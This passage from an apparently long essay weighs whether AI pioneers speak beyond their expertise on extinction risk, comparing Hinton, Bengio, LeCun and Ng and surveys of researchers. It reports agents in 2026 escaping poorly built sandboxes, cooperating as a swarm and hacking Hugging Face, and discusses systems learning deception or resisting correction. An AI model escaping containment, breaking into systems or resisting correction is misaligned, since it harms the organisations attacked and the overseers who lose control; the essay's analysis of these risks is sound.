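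Ballantyne concludes that experts who trespass on another field should not trust their skills there until they have a track record in it, just as a classical pianist who claims to play jazz should have to demonstrate it. The closest thing the pioneers have to such a track record is their record of forecasting AI. Even a skill that carries over perfectly doesn't give someone knowledge of the new field's evidence.

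DiPaolo (2021) argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that this analysis is too limited. He wants an explanation that also covers trespassers who do not admit that they are trespassing, and that makes the trespasser's expertise matter. On his account, trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects how vulnerable novices are. An engineer who gives his opinions on politics at a family dinner does little harm, since nobody at the table takes his engineering degree as a reason to believe him. But many people presumably took Pauling's Nobel Prizes as a reason to buy vitamin C, and they had no way to check his claims.

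If DiPaolo is right, much depends on how the pioneers present themselves. Bengio opens his 2023 FAQ by saying that he is not an ethics expert, and he has also remarked that the poll needs more than AI expertise. Together, these statements are a real concession, and more than Pauling seems to have offered.

A disclaimer may not be enough, however. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that expert witnesses must stay within their field, and that they still trespass if they merely add that they are not speaking as experts. A Senate hearing has looser rules than a trial, but the senators who heard Bengio in July 2023 had also invited him as an expert. Few people who saw a headline about a "godfather of AI" will have read the preamble to the FAQ.

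### The parts of the extinction claim

How far the pioneers are speaking outside their expertise depends on which part of their warning we consider. Levy gives a parallel from the pandemic. Someone who can assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to assess whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the costs. Virology therefore covers only part of the question of whether to lock down.

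The claim that AI may cause human extinction also has several parts. For extinction to happen, AI systems must become capable enough to threaten everyone, some of them must pursue goals that lead to mass death, institutions must fail to stop them, and humanity must be unable to recover. The table shows which fields are relevant to each part.

| Part of the claim | Fields that bear on it | Position of a machine learning scientist |
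|---|---|---|
| What systems will be able to do | Machine learning, chip engineering, economics | Mostly an insider |
| What goals they will have | Machine learning, AI safety research, decision theory, philosophy | Insider on training, often an outsider on the rest |
| How institutions will respond | Political science, law, economics, computer security, public health | Outsider |
| Whether humanity could recover | Epidemiology, ecology, agriculture, demography, history | Outsider |

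The pioneers know most about capabilities. People like Hinton and LeCun are well placed to notice a basic limitation in a training method. But how fast AI improves also depends on how much computing power companies can buy, and therefore on investors, chip factories and power stations. A designer of learning algorithms has no special knowledge of these.

Bengio's account of how reinforcement learning can reward deception is within his field, but the more general argument, that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist correction, came mostly from outside machine learning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that only 21% of the experts surveyed were familiar with the argument's usual name, "instrumental convergence". Field quotes the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who says that a software developer is not necessarily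 a cybersecurity expert. In Ballantyne's terms, researchers who don't know the name probably have the skills to assess the argument but lack the evidence. They could get that evidence by reading, which makes this the easiest kind of trespass to correct.

We learn very little about institutions from machine learning, yet Bengio's FAQ makes many claims about them. He cites the history of genocide and war to show that somebody might deliberately misuse AI. He expects organised criminals would carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that an AI was paying them. He also thinks the most powerful systems would be safest in the hands of international organisations that serve no single country or company.

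These suggestions are sensible, and some are probably right. But a criminologist could say how gangs check who is hiring them, and a political scientist would ask who would control the international organisation and what would stop a government from cheating. Bengio's work on neural networks doesn't help him answer these questions.

Whether humanity could recover from a disaster is a question even further from machine learning. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive, and their ability to rebuild would depend on factors such as farming and disease. Bengio can often avoid this question because he also counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as a catastrophe, but the statement he signed in May 2023 was specifically about extinction. Someone who expects a hostile superintelligence to remain in charge might reply that it would never let the survivors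 recover. Recovery would then depend on the capabilities and goals of AI systems, which the pioneers know more about.

Some invented numbers show how much the last two parts matter. Suppose a laureate knows that the first part has a probability of 80% and the second, given the first, 50%, so the chance that both hold is 40%. If the probabilities of the remaining two could each be anywhere between 10% and 90%, the chance of extinction is between 0.4% and about 32%. Even knowing the first two probabilities exactly would leave the laureate's estimate uncertain by a factor of 81.

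Ballantyne does allow experts to contribute to such a question without trespassing, by making conditional claims. A machine learning scientist can say that if existing defences would fail against a certain kind of system, then catastrophe is likely within a given number of years, and let people who study defences judge whether they would fail. The poll in Bengio's FAQ comes close to this, since it asks for separate probabilities, most of them conditional. A computer scientist could answer the questions about capability and misaligned goals and skip the others. Hinton has been less careful. According to *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he personally puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%. This single figure covers the whole compound question, so nobody can tell how much of it comes from his knowledge of neural networks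 and how much from his guesses about politics.

### Contributing to a field and conversing in it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have tried to say how much an outsider has to learn before others should count them as an expert. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they write that in the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists and the public thought a good scientific training let people speak with authority in their own field, "and often in other fields too". Later sociologists undermined this idea so thoroughly that they could no longer say what distinguished experts from anyone else. Collins and Evans call this an academic problem, though one that might become practical later. They point out that politicians have to decide who counts as an expert before scientists have reached a consensus.

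Their solution is to look at experience instead of credentials. People with *contributory expertise* can do a field's work, such as running its experiments, while people with *interactional expertise* can't do the work but can discuss it competently with those who do. According to an American Scientist review of the pair's later book, Collins is himself the model case. He spent so long studying physicists who search for gravitational waves that he can pass for an expert when discussing the subject, although he can't perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

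A 2007 table of kinds of expertise, summarised in the notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), ranks knowledge from a field's literature below interactional expertise. Someone who has only read the papers may not know which of them the field considers important.

By these standards, Bengio's position has changed since 2023. He already had contributory expertise in machine learning, but when he first read seriously about AI safety, his knowledge of it came almost entirely from the literature. He now runs a laboratory that designs safe systems and publishes research on loss of control, so he contributes to that field as well. Chairing the International AI Safety Report has involved long discussions with more than a hundred experts, including some in policy and security, and has probably given him some interactional expertise in those two fields. The same is harder to say of Hinton,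 who makes his case mainly in talks and interviews.

But interactional expertise needs insiders who can recognise it. Physicists can tell whether Collins is talking sense about gravitational waves, but nobody has the expertise to make that judgement about human extinction as a whole. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper in the same research programme, also warns against letting people join technical disputes just by invoking the concept. Bengio's chairing of a committee, however impressive, would be weak evidence of interactional expertise without some sign that the specialists found his grasp of their subjects adequate.

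Collins and Evans's theory also recognises the expertise of some people without prestige. It calls people "experience-based experts" if they have specialist knowledge that no degree or certificate recognises. Yudkowsky, who taught himself, had been arguing about the dangers of AI for most of two decades before Hinton left Google. On the narrow question of what a very capable system's goals might lead it to do, he has more relevant experience than either laureate had in 2023. That doesn't make him right, but anyone who believed the argument only when Hinton repeated it was responding to prestige in neural networks, which has little to do with that question.

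### Critics who apply this to AI

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an extreme version of the objection. The essayist writes that you should trust your physician over an eight-year-old to read an MRI scan, but may want to give their judgements of a coming apocalypse equal weight. The essayist argues that forecasts more than ten years ahead, which rest on several assumptions, concern things that nobody can know. If so, replacing computer scientists with political scientists would not improve the forecasts.

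This argument seems too strong. A physician knows more than a child about some ways the world might end, such as a pandemic, even if she can't predict when one will happen. And Bengio saw in 2023 that training might teach models to deceive. Long forecasts are very uncertain, but some parts of them are less uncertain than others.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who assess the social effects of technology, make a more detailed criticism. They reviewed academic papers about AI as an existential risk. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly journals, and found 233 papers. Removing duplicates and papers that didn't meet their criteria left 81, and at least two of the researchers read each one.

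Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers define dangerous AI by speculative traits such as consciousness or sentience, and tend to assume, without showing how, that machines will acquire them. Many calculate dates or probabilities, which they think give a misleading air of precision and turn an author into an "expert". Almost none discuss the conditions that AI development depends on, such as investment, the supply of chips and the power of technology companies. One of the few exceptions is a paper by Thorstad, who argues that growth in AI's abilities will run into limits on resources and the laws of physics. Most of the papers' authors are computer scientists and engineers, some are analytical philosophers, and few are social scientists.

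Bareis and colleagues end by asking what AI hype does to scientific authority, since notable computer scientists such as Hinton and Bengio make some of the strongest claims. Their review supports the charge that computer scientists are trespassing on other fields. If extinction is a hybridized question, one that needs expertise from several fields, a literature written mostly by computer scientists will tend to neglect institutions and recovery, as the literature they reviewed does.

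The review is weaker evidence about the pioneers themselves, though. One of its 81 papers proposes humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs", and another defines an intelligent machine as a sentient one. Bengio's argument doesn't depend on either idea, since a system doesn't have to be conscious to pursue a goal. The search also left out books, blogs and unpublished papers, where much of this debate takes place. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical writers seem to publish outside the two databases, so the search itself may partly explain the shortage of social science.

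Their conclusion has also held up badly. They describe the futures in these papers as speculative "wishful-worries" that policymakers need not prioritize. The review came out in January 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack provides little evidence about extinction, but after it governments could no longer treat loss of control as merely speculative.

### Does anyone own the question?

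Defenders of the pioneers can reply that Hinton isn't trespassing, because no other field owns the question of AI risk. The economics writer Noah Smith replies to Ballantyne in a similar way in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* Ballantyne had accused the biologist Richard Dawkins of trespassing on the philosophy of religion. Smith asks why philosophers should own questions about God when clergy and sociologists study religion too. Several commenters then told him that many religious studies scholars regard philosophers of religion as trespassers.

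The reply seems stronger for AI than for religion, because no established discipline studies extinction by AI as a whole. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats the disagreement among scientists as a sign that the technical field is immature and advises readers to look at the arguments instead. *Friend or Foe?* (2023) recommends more charity towards trespassers in general.

By this argument, Hinton has as much right to speak as anyone else but no special claim to be believed. The argument applies only to the question of AI risk as a whole. Epidemiologists do know more than computer scientists about surviving a pandemic, and lawyers know more about liability, so a computer scientist who makes confident claims on those subjects is still overstepping their expertise.

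A second reply is that people can gain new expertise through study. Ballantyne agrees, and gives the example of Al Mele, a philosopher who learned enough neuroscience to judge scientists' claims that free will is an illusion. He also suggests that people should never trespass alone, because there is more reason to believe an answer if a colleague from the other field has tested it and thinks it sounds right. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassing is justifiable more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided the trespasser has the relevant skills and evidence and knows how and to whom to defer.

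Bengio does fairly well on these tests. The report he chairs, for instance, draws on specialists in other fields. The extinction statement's signatories also came from several fields, but it is less impressive as a collaboration because people can sign the same sentence without checking each other's reasoning.

If this second reply succeeds, however, the argument no longer depends on prestige. Bengio's authority on AI risk would come from the safety work he has done since 2023 rather than from his Turing Award, and a researcher with no prizes who has done the same work for ten years would have at least as much.

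### Trespassing by the sceptics

The objection also applies to scientists who dismiss the danger. Ng, also a machine learning scientist, wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (June 2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction may prevent people from dealing with the harm AI does to society today. Richards studies computer science and neuroscience and holds a chair at Mila, the institute Bengio founded. But whether concern about extinction distracts people from present harms is a question about politics and public attention, and Richards's research gives him no more authority on it than Bengio's gives him on insurance.

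Social scientists can also trespass on computer science. Bareis and colleagues criticise computer scientists for neglecting other disciplines, but in their own account of famous contests between humans and machines, they mistakenly call AlphaGo, the system that mastered the board game Go, "Aleph Alpha", which is the name of a German AI company. The slip doesn't affect their argument, but a machine learning researcher would have caught it, which rather supports Ballantyne's advice not to trespass alone.

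If everyone took Ballantyne's advice about modesty, the two sides would move closer together. Hinton would become less confident that AI will kill everyone and lower his estimate, while Ng would become less confident that there is no meaningful risk and raise his. The charge of trespassing therefore doesn't support an estimate near zero, so it is no reason to ignore the danger, though some who make it seem to hope it is. On Price's argument, even a moderate estimate would justify precautions.

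Sceptics are in a somewhat stronger position, though, because the extinction claim fails if any one of its four parts is false. A scientist who argues that today's methods will never produce a dangerously capable system, as LeCun does of large language models, can make the whole case within machine learning. To argue that AI could cause extinction, Hinton also has to make claims about governments and human survival. He could stay within his field by claiming only that much more capable systems are coming and that their makers don't know how to control what those systems will try to do. Other experts would have to work out how bad that is, but it would still be a serious warning that he is well qualified to give.

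## LeCun and Ng as rival authorities

LeCun rejects even the narrow warning that falls within Hinton's expertise in machine learning. He doubts that the systems that companies are now scaling up will reach human-level intelligence, and he thinks engineers can control the systems that do. Ng argues more about probabilities and motives. Neither has changed his position much since 2023. In June of that year, LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). In October 2026, he told Forlini that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

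### Why LeCun thinks language models fall short

A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. LeCun thinks its fluency misleads people about how far this method can go. At an industry event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. He concluded that understanding language "turns out to be easy", unlike understanding the real world (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

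LeCun explains the gap by predictability. Predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where the sequences are fairly regular, but most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict than text. He wants AI to learn a world model, which takes the present state of the world, s, and an action the system is considering, a, and predicts the state that would follow:

predicted next state = f(s, a)

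His company's design predicts a compressed description of the next state instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

In talks he gave in 2023, LeCun added a mathematical objection. Suppose each word a model produces has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of n words stays correct is then

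(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each word, is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer stays correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer about once in 22,000 attempts. This objection looks much weaker now because models learned to notice and correct their own mistakes. By late 2026 they were writing long proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, which they couldn't have done if every mistake made the whole answer wrong.

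LeCun conceded in Seoul that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he said current AI, outside mathematics and software, only reproduces knowledge people already had.

Mathematics and software are large exceptions, though. AI research consists mostly of the two, so systems that are good at both can help build their successors, perhaps including LeCun's world models. Hacking also takes only software. LeCun's point about robots has held up much better, and it matters for any scenario in which machines have to run mines and power stations without people.

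LeCun expects a better kind of AI to overcome the limits he sees in language models, and he is trying to build it. His argument is therefore about which method will lead to human-level AI and how soon. Even if he is right, that is very little evidence about whether the resulting system will be safe.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In Scientific American in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador disputed the common assumption that a very intelligent machine would want power because intelligent people sometimes do. They argued that humans compete for dominance because evolution favoured that drive in a social species, and that intelligence does not create it. AI systems did not evolve that way, so in their view the systems will lack the drive unless someone builds it in.

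Zador and LeCun's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers machine ambition from human ambition, but Hinton doesn't make that inference. As Ma reported, he worries about subgoals that a system may derive from some other task, and the argument doesn't rule those out.

LeCun proposes to address the risk through system design. In Seoul, he asked how anyone could make sure a system acts safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its own actions. He argues that a system with a world model could predict the result of each action before taking it and reject any action that breaks a rule its makers have fixed. The proposal is serious, but it works only if the rules cover everything that matters and the predictions are accurate in unfamiliar situations. A system that predicts consequences well would also be better at pursuing a badly chosen goal. Bengio prefers to separate prediction from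 the pursuit of goals, as in his Scientist AI.

### Leaky sandboxes and jet aircraft

LeCun and Bengio disagree about the events of 2026. AFP reported in September that Bengio regards autonomous agents as the central threat because they can break into computers and manipulate people. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the escaped agents, including those that hacked Hugging Face. He blamed the escapes on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity.

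LeCun is probably right that better containment would have prevented the attack. But the Challenger explosion was preventable too, and the engineers who warned of it were still right to worry. If leading laboratories can't build a secure sandbox for the agents of 2026, that is a reason to doubt they will build one for more capable agents.

He also said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do. Presumably nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so he must mean that they were pursuing an assigned goal by whatever means they found. Hinton fears something very close to this. The two men agree on much of how this behavior arises but disagree about whether engineers will fix the problem in time.

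LeCun is confident because engineers have made other dangerous machines safe. According to 박, he said in Seoul that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers. He also expects AI to improve gradually and in several areas at once, so he doesn't expect a superhuman system to suddenly appear and take over.

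Jets are a useful comparison because early ones were dangerous and modern ones are extremely safe. Engineers made them safer partly by investigating crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people and left everyone else free to redesign the aircraft. The same method can work for AI if its failures stay small enough to learn from, as the attack on Hugging Face was. The two sides dispute whether all later failures will be. Regulators also have to certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, which is closer to the licensing Bengio wants than to anything LeCun has campaigned for. LeCun opposed California's SB 1047, which required much less than licensing.

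Progress that happens "gradually" can still be fast. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum, Bengio reminded senators that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. Seven years later, by LeCun's own account, AI was proving theorems.

### Ng's search for a reason to worry

Ng first responded to the extinction statement in his June 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*, which is more open-minded than his later reputation suggests. He wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but was puzzled by their fear. He cited Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, who thought that a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share it. He also compared the fear to earlier panics, such as the belief that elevators caused brain fever. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had raised similar alarms about a decade before, but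 Ng noticed that this time prominent scientists agreed.

Ng thought so highly of some of the scientists who feared AI that he felt obliged to make sure he understood the risk, and he promised to talk to people who believed in it and report back. This was probably the best use anyone made of the pioneers' prestige in 2023, because Ng treated their fear as a reason to look for an argument rather than as a substitute for one.

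Ng spoke with Hinton that month. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they agreed that AI researchers needed a consensus on the risks like the one climate scientists have on warming. Hinton said that as long as researchers disagreed, other people could pick whichever opinion suited them. Both wanted the field to settle whether chatbots understand what they say. Hinton thought they do, because predicting the next word well requires rich interactions between learned features. More than three years later, researchers have not reached the consensus Hinton and Ng wanted.

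That Halloween, Ng reported his findings in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in The Batch. The people he consulted worried that someone might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI might drive humans to extinction by accident, as humans have done to other species. He found their arguments vague and thought they amounted to saying "it could happen". This criticism is partly fair, but in May 2023 Bengio had described specific ways people might come to build a rogue AI, and Ng's letter does not discuss them.

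Unlike most sceptics, Ng then offered his own calculation. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to the same Senate forum as Bengio's in December 2023, he divided one scenario for extinction within 100 years into three steps and multiplied their probabilities. The table compares his figures with invented ones that a more worried reader might choose.

| Step | Ng's estimate | A more worried reader |
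|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Under 0.1% | 10% |
| Other leading AI systems fail to spot it or stop it | Under 1% | 50% |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | Under 1% | 10% |
| All three | Under 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 |

The worried reader's answer is 50,000 times larger, although none of the individual figures is outlandish. Ng says his numbers are only illustrative and his assumptions debatable. Bengio's poll uses much the same method, so the two men differ mainly over the inputs.

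Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is estimated assuming that the earlier steps have happened. A system capable enough to try to cause human extinction would probably also be good at hiding and at obtaining weapons, so the second and third figures should be higher than they would be for an ordinary malfunction. The calculation also leaves out people who deliberately give an AI a murderous goal. Ng discusses bioweapons separately and gives no number for them. He says most of the biologists he asked thought they would still be hard to make.

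The events of 2026 count against some of Ng's reasons, though they provide little evidence about his overall estimate. He gave the first step a low probability partly because the advanced systems of 2023 had already learned that people want them to obey the law and do no harm, but OpenAI's agents still broke into another organisation's computers. He expected other AI systems to raise the alarm, but the agents in the swarm worked together. He thought defenders had the advantage in cybersecurity because they can patch holes as AI finds them, except where an attacker has much better AI than its victim. The attack on Hugging Face may have been an exception of this kind.

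The attack also raises a problem for Ng's views on regulation. He compares AI models to electric motors and wants governments to regulate the blender or the car, not the motor. In his terms, a model still being tested inside a company's data centre is technology and not yet an application. OpenAI's agents were still at that stage, so rules that covered only applications would not have applied to them.

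### Who gains from talk of extinction

Ng told the senators that large companies exaggerate the danger to win rules, such as licensing, that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors and open-source software. He added that nonprofits raise money to fight "phantoms" and that individuals gain visibility and speaking fees. In 2026 he wrote in his newsletter issue *Seedance makes a splash* that leading laboratories promote stories of AI takeover because such stories make their technology sound powerful. In September he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again using them for publicity and to shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that her outlet's reporting on the September wave found people imitating one another, with no sign of coordination.

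The companies' conduct only partly fits the charge. Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 a year later. And an incentive to say something doesn't make it false. Ng accepts this in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, written a year after the first Halloween letter. He says motives are hard to guess and arguments about substance should matter most.

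LeCun and Ng explain the warnings differently. LeCun told Forlini that chief executives who say AI could kill everyone are running the worst marketing campaign imaginable. He blames the warnings on ideology, especially effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. He called Amodei "deluded". The two accounts are compatible if the warnings impress regulators and investors but frighten the public. Still, a sceptic who cites both men should say whether the companies are cynical or sincere, because Amodei is unlikely to believe in a danger he invented for profit.

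### Dissent inside Bengio's institute

Some of the most careful opposition came from people who work near Bengio. Three of the four scientists who wrote the 2023 essay in the magazine Noema belong to Mila: Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar. The fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, where Hinton had worked until that spring.

Richards and colleagues accept that a rogue superintelligence could conceivably wipe out humanity, and they support some research on the risk. But they deny that reducing this risk should be a global priority, which is what the extinction statement asks for. Their essay therefore answers the statement more directly than LeCun's ridicule does.

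They start from biology. Species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and greater intelligence was not the deciding factor. Plants helped cause a mass extinction of animals that were probably more intelligent. AI doesn't fit any of these patterns yet. It depends on people for power stations, chips, cables and mines, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. Before it could do without them, people would have to automate the whole chain of production, and each major step would give them a chance to see the danger growing and intervene.

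The checkpoints are the most useful part of the essay because anyone can watch for them. The essay's expectation of slow progress in robotics matches what LeCun was still saying in October 2026. But a checkpoint helps only if people stop when they reach it, and competing companies or countries may prefer to continue. An AI might also manipulate people into doing the physical work. Richards and colleagues propose countering this with public education and technical defences like those used against online fraud, which seems weak against something much cleverer than a human fraudster.

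Richards and colleagues also argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that a danger described as infinitely bad, however unlikely, will draw attention away from surveillance, job losses and other harms. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Price's reply, that the probabilities are far from tiny, applies here too, and Richards and colleagues do not say what probability would change their minds.

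Dissent from close colleagues is somewhat more informative than dissent from strangers. Researchers at Mila could easily learn Bengio's reasons, and they had little to gain from publicly contradicting their institute's founder. If he had a decisive insight that was hard to put on paper, they were among the people most likely to have picked it up. However, three researchers are too few to show what Mila as a whole thinks, and people can hear a good argument many times without accepting it.

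### How other people use the two names

News outlets often present LeCun as a counterweight. Taylor's headline in June 2023 contrasted the fears of almost half of a group of chief executives with the view of one "A.I. godfather". In 2026, *Don't listen to CEOs*, in the trade publication Capacity, said that LeCun's view carries "particular weight" because he is arguably one of AI's architects. People make the same argument for listening to Hinton. TIME's *Yann LeCun* even gives LeCun the same history of early mockery and later success as Hinton.

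Others cite LeCun for reassurance. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) recommends his advice to anyone upset by "AI doomerism" and mentions his Turing Award and 40 years in the field. In it, LeCun says that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. Ng has reported similar fears among students who use courses from a company he invested in. Their distress is a good reason to speak carefully about the risk, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is. A frightened teenager who feels better after reading LeCun has deferred to him, just as Hinton's listeners deferred to Hinton.

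People who believe the warnings cite LeCun and Ng as evidence that experts disagree. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, names both men and then describes an imaginary case in which physicists can grow ever larger bombs without understanding how they work, two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warn of disaster, and the other third call the warning ridiculous. Nobody would find that disagreement comforting, but the comparison assumes that AI is like a bomb, which LeCun disputes. The website also says that the dismissive scientists offer little counterargument, which is unfair to Ng's calculation and LeCun's case about world models.

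### Two laureates against one

The "two-thirds" in the bomb story refers to two of three people. On the day of the extinction statement, The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) already identified Hinton and Bengio as two of the three Turing Award winners and noted that LeCun had not signed. Forlini also describes LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

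A simple model shows how little this count is worth. Suppose each laureate has the same probability, q, of being right about whether AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and they judge independently. LeCun's no cancels one yes, so the three verdicts together multiply a reader's odds by

q / (1 − q)

If q is 60%, a reader who starts at 10% should move to about 14%. But if Hinton and Bengio would always agree with each other, their two votes count as one, LeCun's vote cancels it, and the reader should stay at 10%. The real case is in between, since one of Hinton's arguments helped change Bengio's mind but Bengio also did a great deal of his own work. The reader should end up closer to 10% than to 14%.

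The tally also depends on whom one counts. Adding Ng makes it two against two. Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley whom the journal Science once described as the most influential computer scientist, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a "science-fiction term". Adding him makes it three against two, although he supervised Ng's doctorate, so the two are not fully independent. Aidan Gomez, the co-inventor of the transformer whom O'Brien quoted in 2023, could be a fourth sceptic, and Hinton had invested in his company. On the other side, one could add Russell, Sutskever and Hellman. There is no principled place to stop, and counting only the three laureates means relying on the Turing committee's choice of whom to honour for an unrelated achievement.

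Counting the scientists on each side also ignores how likely each one thinks extinction is. Someone who gave Hinton's figure of over 50% a weight of one third and assumed the other two laureates put the risk at zero would still get about 17%. On Price's argument, that is far more than enough to justify research and precautions, so for that purpose it hardly matters which side has the majority.

Averaging also has problems. Setting aside that Ng's figure covers a single scenario, the ordinary average of Hinton's 50% and Ng's 1 in 10 million is 25%. Another common method, multiplying their odds and taking the square root, gives about 1 in 3,200. The results differ by a factor of almost 800, and the scientists' prestige is no help in choosing between the methods. Ng was right to tell the senators that they needed something better than appeals to authority and averages of opinion.

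### One standard for both sides

Few people in this dispute treat authority consistently. LeCun has called it a "simple fact" that people terrified of human-level AI are rarely those who build AI models. This appeal to builders' authority became much harder to defend once Hinton and Bengio spoke out. Ng objects to appeals to authority, but his own letters and testimony rely on Manning and on unnamed biologists. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves, just after citing Hinton's Nobel Prize and the hundreds of AI scientists who signed the extinction statement.

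Psychological explanations also apply to both sides. Ng suggests that people who warn about AI feel pressure to stay consistent with what they have already said. As Constantin points out, Ng has been saying nearly the same thing since 2023, so the explanation fits him equally well. People tend to see LeCun's steadiness as good judgement if they agree with him and as stubbornness if they don't. It is hard to admire Hinton for defending neural networks against his whole field and then fault LeCun for defending an unpopular view of language models.

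Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, proposes the stricter rule that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Ball applies this rule to people who predict an apocalypse. Applied evenly, it would also discount LeCun, who is building a company around world models, and Ng, who invests in AI start-ups. It would discount Hinton less than either of them because he is retired.

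## The case for trusting the field as a whole over famous individuals

Even if a reader allows for their interests, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng are only four of the thousands of people who do research on AI. A layperson who wants to know what experts believe could look at the spread of opinion across the whole field. A few famous researchers are a poor sample of it, because prize committees mostly reward results that are decades old and journalists tend to call whoever has the strongest opinion.

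Estimates by well-known individuals range from Yampolskiy's 99% to LeCun's under 1%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, so a reporter can get almost any answer by choosing whom to call. Even Hinton seems to adjust his public estimate to account for colleagues who are less worried. He has publicly given a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades, but his own independent assessment is above 50%.

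Very small samples are unreliable even when nobody in them is famous. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), the website The Conversation asked five experts that question, and three said no. If only 30% of all experts would say no, a random sample of five would still have a majority saying no about one time in six.

Famous scientists may also be unusually sure of themselves. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in the sociology of technology that predicts the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. If so, a debate between Hinton and LeCun doesn't show how uncertain ordinary researchers are.

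### The 2023 survey

Katja Grace leads the best-known survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the round that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. They tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. They offered participants $50 and described the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people who feared AI would have no special reason to accept.

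Almost all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. One was about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The other had three versions, which the researchers assigned at random.

| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
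| People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Kestin and Soares report a mean of 16.2% for the second outcome in the table. This is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The median is the better measure of the typical researcher's opinion, but the mean shows that a good many people in the field are much more worried.

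The median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent. The gap is also smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share who answered at least 10% was 47% for the general version and 51% for the loss of control version, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

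Wording had a much larger effect on questions about timing. When Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 17 years, but it was 34 years when they named particular years and asked for probabilities. They also asked a similar-sounding question about when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast was 2116, compared with 2047 for tasks.

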